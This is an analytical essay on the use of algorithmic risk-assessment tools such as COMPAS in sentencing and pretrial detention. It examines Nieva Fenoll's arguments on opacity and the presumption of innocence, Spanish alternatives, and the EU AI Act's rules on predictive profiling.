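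Publishing the weights would work for a simple sum like COMPAS, but it would help much less with a model with millions of parameters, which a defendant could download and still not understand. Nieva-Fenoll compares the inside of such a machine to tangled skeins in which it is hard to find the right thread, and he accepts that even insiders sometimes struggle to follow how an algorithm develops. His argument therefore supports a stricter rule, that courts should not use a tool to decide a person's liberty if nobody can explain its result to that person. The loss in accuracy may be small, because a formula with two facts predicted about as well as COMPAS in Broward County.

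### Judges are opaque too

A defender of the tools can answer that judges don't disclose how they weigh each factor either. Nieva-Fenoll concedes this more fully than most critics would. Judges convict "beyond reasonable doubt", he writes, though nobody specifies when they have reached that point. Often they first sense what happened and then write reasons to fit the result they think just. A higher court may uphold those reasons by intuition too. The law then protects the decision as final, as if the judge were infallible.

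Nieva Fenoll answers that judges should give up intuition, as doctors did. In his view, their opacity is a fault to repair and doesn't justify adding a second opaque decision-maker. His position is consistent, but it concerns judges as he would like them to be. Until they change, a defendant may face a choice between a secret formula and a judge's unexplained intuition, and the formula at least gives the same result for the same inputs.

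A better reply, which does not depend on reforming judges, is that a judge must defend a decision publicly, however obscure the private route to it, and an appeal court can reject a bad defence. In *Sobre inteligencia artificial, decisiones judiciales y vacíos de argumentación*, Bonsignore Fouquet treats a judicial decision as the product of an argument that justifies it, and finds that view hard to reconcile with instruments closed to outside scrutiny. Such instruments can leave what he calls argumentation voids, blind spots in the justification. If Horne had written only that Loomis was dangerous because of his record, an appeal court could have examined the record, but when the reason given is a high COMPAS score, the court cannot examine what lies behind it. Bradley's demand for independent reasons reduces the harm, since the sentence must stand without the score, but it also raises the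 question of what the score is for.

Spanish law may restrict secret algorithms more than Wisconsin law does. Sánchez Vilanova, in *El uso de algoritmos predictivos en el Derecho penal*, contrasts Loomis with a February 2020 judgment of the District Court of The Hague. The Dutch government had used a system called SyRI, which combined data on people's income, debts, pensions and housing to flag likely tax and benefit fraud. The government would not disclose the risk model or the indicators, and it had no duty to tell people the system had flagged them. The court held that this violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Sánchez Vilanova concludes that secret algorithms in Spanish criminal proceedings would breach the right to effective judicial protection.

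The comparison has limits, which she partly acknowledges. SyRI selected people for investigation, and the ruling was about privacy. The people affected might never learn of their risk report, whereas Loomis had a copy of his. But a person facing prison has more at stake than one facing a benefits inquiry, and it would be odd if he had a weaker claim to know how the state had rated him.

The written warnings are Bradley's main safeguard, but how much they achieve is doubtful. EPIC's *Wisconsin Supreme Court Upholds Use of Sentencing Algorithms, But Recognizes Risks* (2016) quotes the law professor Danielle Citron's objection that people tend to rely on automated decisions "even when they suspect system malfunction". A judge also cannot work out from the warnings how much to adjust a score. Reading that some studies have raised doubts about minority offenders' scores does not help a judge decide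 whether to treat a black defendant's 8 as a 7, a 5 or an 8. The Dane County trial is some evidence that Citron's fear is exaggerated, but it involved a different tool and did not test warnings.

### A convicted man

Loomis concerned the sentencing of a man who had pleaded guilty, so it does not settle whether a court may use COMPAS to order pretrial detention. The defendant challenged the tool's use only at sentencing, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court observed that due process requirements vary with the kind of decision.

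One of Bradley's objections would not apply at a detention hearing. She thought a risk score was a poor guide to the length of a sentence because a sentence also serves to punish and deter, whereas detention before trial is openly about future danger. But that difference would also weaken her main safeguard. In sentencing Loomis, Horne could point to the seriousness of the crime and a long record under supervision. The judge in Lleida has to decide whether Rui, the electrician accused of the warehouse burglary, will flee, tamper with evidence or reoffend, so a score meant to predict one of these comes much closer to deciding the case. Rui, who has not admitted anything, would also have far less time to find an expert like Thompson.

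## Presumption of innocence, and what Nieva Fenoll would let a tool do

The judge deciding whether to detain Rui must treat him as innocent while estimating what he will do next. Whether a risk score makes that harder depends on what the presumption of innocence is for. Nieva Fenoll gave his answer in a 2013 book, *La duda en el proceso penal* ("Doubt in criminal proceedings"), before he wrote about software.

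### A rule against a prejudice

Nieva Fenoll (2016) returned to the question in *La razón de ser de la presunción de inocencia*, beginning with rumours. People readily believe bad news about someone and tend to doubt good news. When the police arrest a suspect, most newspaper readers assume he is guilty. Nieva Fenoll quotes versions of "no smoke without fire" in five languages. He attributes this social prejudice to fear of anyone who seems dangerous, the habit of following the crowd, and even the bonds people form by gossiping. He also blames the old inquisitorial trials, in which the same judge investigated and tried a suspect, and almost always convicted him. In his view, judges share the prejudice, and the presumption of innocence exists to counteract it by obliging them to take seriously the possibility that the accused is innocent.

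Lawyers more often call the presumption a rule about the burden of proof, under which the accused wins if the evidence is insufficient. Nieva Fenoll replies that such rules matter only when there is no evidence at all, and that such a case never reaches trial. Others equate the presumption with a standard of proof, "beyond reasonable doubt", but he thinks nobody has defined when a doubt is reasonable. He prefers to call the presumption a general principle that guides the judge from the first hearing to the judgment. For example, a judge deciding which evidence to admit should not favour items because they are likely to incriminate.

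In Bell v. Wolfish (1979), the US Supreme Court treated the presumption of innocence as a rule about proof at trial, with no bearing on the rights of people held before trial. On Nieva Fenoll's account, it also applies at the detention hearing and arguably matters most there, because the judge has so little evidence to set against the prejudice.

His account is weaker on the judgment itself. He writes that the judge will choose whichever version seems more probable, and will use the presumption to decide the case only when guilt and innocence look equally plausible. Most criminal lawyers would say that a judge who finds guilt merely more likely than not has to acquit.

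### From profile to verdict

A profile records what people who resemble the accused have done, but the court has to establish whether the accused committed the particular crime. In a passage from his 2018 book that Onfray Vivanco (2019) quotes, Nieva Fenoll says that an alcoholic being more disposed to violence is quite different from his having committed a particular homicide.

Even if alcoholics are more likely than other people to kill, the chance that a particular alcoholic committed a given homicide can be negligible. Suppose a city has 100,000 adults, 5,000 of them alcoholics, and an alcoholic is three times as likely as any other adult to kill. If one of these adults commits a homicide and the police know nothing more, the chance that a particular alcoholic did it is 3 in 110,000, compared with 1 in 110,000 for any other adult.

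The profile becomes more dangerous once other evidence has left only a few suspects. If only two men could have committed the homicide, and one of them is an alcoholic, the same ratio makes him 75% likely to be the killer. A judge who simply chose the more probable version would convict him, although only the behavior of other alcoholics distinguishes him from the other man. Nieva Fenoll's description of the judgment would not prevent this, so he needs a separate rule against profiles. He stated one in English in 2022: "No one can be condemned for how they are supposed to be." In the 2018 book, he would keep such patterns out of the criminal investigation altogether.

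In the same passage about the alcoholic, Nieva Fenoll accepts that the man's drinking may later help a court assess whether he is likely to reoffend. But Nieva Fenoll worries about how a tool affects a judge who already has the prejudice. A judge who vaguely distrusts drinkers from poor districts may at least question that feeling, but a high score seems to confirm it scientifically. Neira Pena shares this concern and adds that judges are more likely to follow the tool at the detention stage because they have so little other information.

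Nieva Fenoll thinks the score may influence the verdict as well as the detention decision. In his 2022 Spanish article, he says that judges who are not quite convinced by the evidence sometimes look to the defendant's profile to strengthen their belief in guilt. He gives no example of a judge using a score to do this. In Spain, the investigating judge who normally decides on detention does not try the case. The trial judge could still read in the file that Rui scored 8 out of 10, however, and the separation protects Rui less if Nieva Fenoll is right that trial judges too easily adopt the conclusions of police, prosecutors and investigating judges.

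### The software or the law?

Nieva Fenoll's remaining argument is that predicting an accused person will "reoffend" assumes a first offence nobody has proved. Simón Castellano, his main Spanish opponent, agrees with him about the word. In *Justicia cautelar e inteligencia artificial*, he calls it a clear cognitive bias to speak of repetition before a court has found anyone guilty.

But this objection is stronger against the law than against the software. COMPAS's reoffending scores are not based on the current charge. A Spanish judge has to compare the feared offence with the one charged, and so relies on the unproved burglary more than COMPAS does. A narrower form of the objection does apply to COMPAS, because it counts arrests that led to no conviction.

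European human rights law and Spanish law permit detention to prevent a specific offence. In United States v. Salerno (1987), the US Supreme Court upheld a broader power, a federal statute that let judges detain people awaiting trial if no conditions of release would reasonably protect the public. Chief Justice William Rehnquist reasoned that Congress had meant to prevent danger, not to punish people, so the detention was regulation and did not require a conviction. The statute's safeguards included a hearing with defence counsel and a requirement of clear and convincing evidence of danger.

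Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented, and asked what would happen if a jury acquitted such a defendant. The government would have to release him, although he would be as dangerous as the day before. Marshall concluded that the government was using the charge as evidence that the defendant would commit crimes. His objection, in a case that involved no software, is close to Nieva Fenoll's.

Montserrat de Hoyos Sancho, whom Neira Pena cites, also finds it hard to accept forecasts of danger about someone whom the law presumes innocent, but she draws the opposite conclusion. Since the law already allows detention for dangerousness, she sees little sense in forbidding the use of artificial intelligence (AI) to help assess it. Judges already generalise from other people's behaviour when they rely on "maxims of experience". The Italian jurist Mitja Gialuz also sees no reason to limit what a judge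 may consult, and suspects that Italy's restrictions reflect the legislature's distrust of psychology and criminology.

Nieva Fenoll has no complete answer to this. To be consistent, he would have to oppose detaining people to prevent reoffending, whether a person or software makes the forecast, but his later proposals leave such detention in place. He can still say that software makes an existing wrong worse, because it repeats the same error in every court that uses it and its forecasts are harder to challenge than a prosecutor's. That is a reason for safeguards, and for a ban only if the safeguards fail.

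### Two Spanish alternatives

Simón Castellano thinks leaving judges as they are is the greater danger. He cites the case of Carlos Ruiz Santamaría, known as "El Negro", who fled after judges of the Audiencia Nacional released him on bail in 2001 because of his mental health. The press hounded the judges and the authorities disciplined them. The Supreme Court later annulled the punishment, but Simón Castellano thinks few judges since then have dared to refuse a prosecutor's request for detention.

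The story suggests that judges lean towards detention because everyone sees the mistake when a released defendant flees, while nobody can see that a detained one would have stayed. This bias has nothing to do with mental shortcuts. Simón Castellano wants a system that estimates the real risk statistically, whether the result favours detention or release. He accepts that COMPAS has shown racial bias, and he argues in his book for auditable tools under an independent supervisory body. A low score might give Rui's judge the courage to release him, but a high one would make release even harder to defend if he then fled. The tool would therefore relieve the pressure on judges only when defendants score low.

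Simón Castellano also suggests letting defendants volunteer data such as emails and browsing history. Neira Pena is uneasy about this, because the tool would be more reliable for people who cooperated, and defendants might hand over only what helped them.

Her position lies between his and Nieva Fenoll's. She would allow a tool at the detention stage, but the judge must first decide, without it, whether there is a strong enough case that the accused committed the offence. The judge may consider the forecast only after that, and it must relate to the offence charged. A statute should specify which risks the tools may assess, how the defence can challenge the result, and how the judge must address it in the written reasons. She also points out, as the others do not, that a tool with up-to-date information could alert the court when circumstances change, so that a prisoner does not stay in custody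 because of a risk that has passed.

In principle, Nieva Fenoll's strict order of questions is a good answer to the fear that concern about danger will displace the question of guilt. But a judge who has already seen the risk score cannot easily forget it, so the court would need to withhold it until the judge had settled the first question. The order of questions also does not correct an inaccurate tool.

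### Criteria without a score

In his April 2023 article, Nieva Fenoll proposed a different kind of tool. For precautionary measures, it may suggest ideas to the judge, but it must not send anyone to prison. It could remind the judge of the criteria that personality psychologists use to detect a risk of reoffending, but it must not produce an evaluation that the judge can copy. His complaint that judges paste prepared passages into detention orders helps explain this last restriction.

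Nieva-Fenoll had sketched something similar a year earlier for witness testimony. The judge would respond to a series of prompts about matters such as lighting, distance and stress, entering an assessment of each. The tool would guide the judge's own work instead of forecasting credibility. In Rui's case, such a tool would give no total, but it might prompt the judge to consider what evidence there is of a drinking problem, whether drink played any part in the old theft, and what ties him to Lleida.

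Such a list would probably help judges give better reasons for their decisions. Rui's lawyer could answer each point, and an appeal court could see which ones the judge had ignored. The list might also stop a judge from thinking only of the last defendant who absconded.

Nieva Fenoll's tool is much less certain to reduce errors. He says himself that these criteria work in combination, yet the tool would leave the judge to combine them. People are bad at that, as the experiment by Lin and colleagues suggested. Psychologists do use checklists that end in an overall judgment instead of a sum, but they have training and usually time for a long interview, which a judge on duty lacks. The criteria also fit pretrial decisions poorly, because he takes them from work on RisCanvi, a prison tool.

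His rule would exclude good tools along with bad ones. The Public Safety Assessment, for example, is a short table of points with public weights, so anyone can see how it combines the factors, but the rule would still exclude it because a judge could copy its total. Losing such tools may matter little in practice, judging by the Dane County trial, but it would matter more wherever judges do as badly as Nieva Fenoll says they do.

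### Six phases for a public system

Nieva Fenoll wants the state to build the whole system in six phases, starting with recruitment. The state would hire mathematicians, computer scientists and telecommunications engineers, and perhaps psychologists and sociologists, and would examine their personalities to keep out fanatics. This is an odd request from someone who objects to judging people by profile, although refusing someone a job is far less serious than detaining him. Nieva Fenoll does not explain how the state would recognise a fanatic, or who would decide.

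Next, the state defines the objectives. Simple, repetitive cases could run almost without a judge, though the judge could stop the process if a case turned out to be different. Nieva Fenoll expects fewer errors in these cases than there are now. Collecting money judgments in civil cases could also be largely automatic. A tool would only assist with precautionary measures, evidence and legal reasoning.

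Parliament would then approve these limits by a large majority, in a law that states precisely where a machine may and may never replace the judge. The law would also regulate the recruitment of staff and periodic outside checks on them.

The fourth phase, which could begin at once, is to collect data through questionnaires. Judges and court clerks would explain why they preferred one reading of a statute or believed one witness, in more detail than their written reasons give. This is the least convincing part of the plan. Nieva Fenoll says earlier in the same article that judges often cannot tell why they decide as they do, which means many of their answers would be rationalisations. The questionnaires also would not record which released defendants fled or committed new offences, and without those outcomes nobody could check whether the criteria the tool suggests predict anything.

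In the fifth phase, the engineers build the tool. Nieva Fenoll warns them against loading in every past judgment and letting a program like ChatGPT generate new ones, because it would repeat old errors and case law would stop developing. AI models have become far more capable since 2023, but a better model trained on the same repetitive detention orders would still learn from bad examples.

Finally, Nieva Fenoll would have the state disclose the algorithms to defendants and their lawyers, and experts could always examine them. He says disclosure has to go much further for a machine than for a judge, who is "one of us". A public developer would have no trade secret to protect.

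He doesn't estimate what all this would cost, though he fears that governments will tire of paying for it and sell it off. Public ownership also solves less than he hopes. VioGén belongs to the Spanish state, and it still gave Stefany González Escarramán the lowest grade. The state also prosecutes criminal cases, and he himself distrusts its executive branch. The disclosure requirement is the most valuable part of the plan, and a legislature could impose it on private companies without the other five phases, as Idaho did.

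### A harder tone

Nieva Fenoll's 2018 book is fairly calm about AI, which it presents as helping judges to write judgments and seldom writing them itself. By 2022 he was calling COMPAS "undoubtedly racist" and writing that people whom an algorithm had marked in advance would face precautionary measures at best and unjust convictions at worst. A year later he feared that justice could become the slave of a handful of world bosses, by which he meant the owners of the large technology companies, and he closed with references to Huxley and Orwell.

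Nieva-Fenoll's position on detention changed much less than his tone. According to Neira Pena, he already held in the book that courts should use reoffending forecasts only after conviction. In 2022 he still expected risk programs to be essential in carrying out prison sentences. The 2023 proposal is slightly more permissive, since it lets a tool bring up criteria for reoffending before trial. As he grew more alarmed about who would own the software, he demanded more strongly that the state build its own.

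### What European law now requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 adopts part of his argument. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit an offence. The preamble links the ban to the presumption of innocence and to the principle that people should be judged on their actual behaviour. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. It does not cover tools that help a human assess someone's involvement in a crime from objective, verifiable facts connected with the crime.

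The word "solely" limits the ban considerably. Rui's lawyer could argue that COMPAS falls under it, because the score is based entirely on what sort of person he is and not on the warehouse burglary. The prosecutor would reply that a criminal record is a verifiable fact, that the police have grounds to suspect Rui, and that a human judge makes the decision. The prosecutor would probably win. The company might even deny that a weighted sum is AI, since the Act excludes programs that only follow rules written by people. That defence looks weak, because researchers estimated the weights from data.

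A COMPAS-like tool would then count as high-risk. The Act's high-risk category includes systems that help judges research facts and apply the law, and systems that police or prison authorities use to assess the risk of reoffending. A tool of either kind can sometimes fall outside the category if it only does preparatory work, but not if it profiles people. Nieva Fenoll's list of prompts might therefore fall outside it, but COMPAS could not.

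The developer of a high-risk system must examine its data for bias, document how it works and design it so that a person can oversee it and disregard its output. The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind.

The Act is more permissive than Nieva Fenoll on the two points he cares about most. It allows a tool to give the judge a score, and it does not require the developer to publish the formula. A person seriously affected by a decision can demand a clear explanation of the system's role in it, but Rui could learn that his score had counted against him without learning how much of it came from the old theft.
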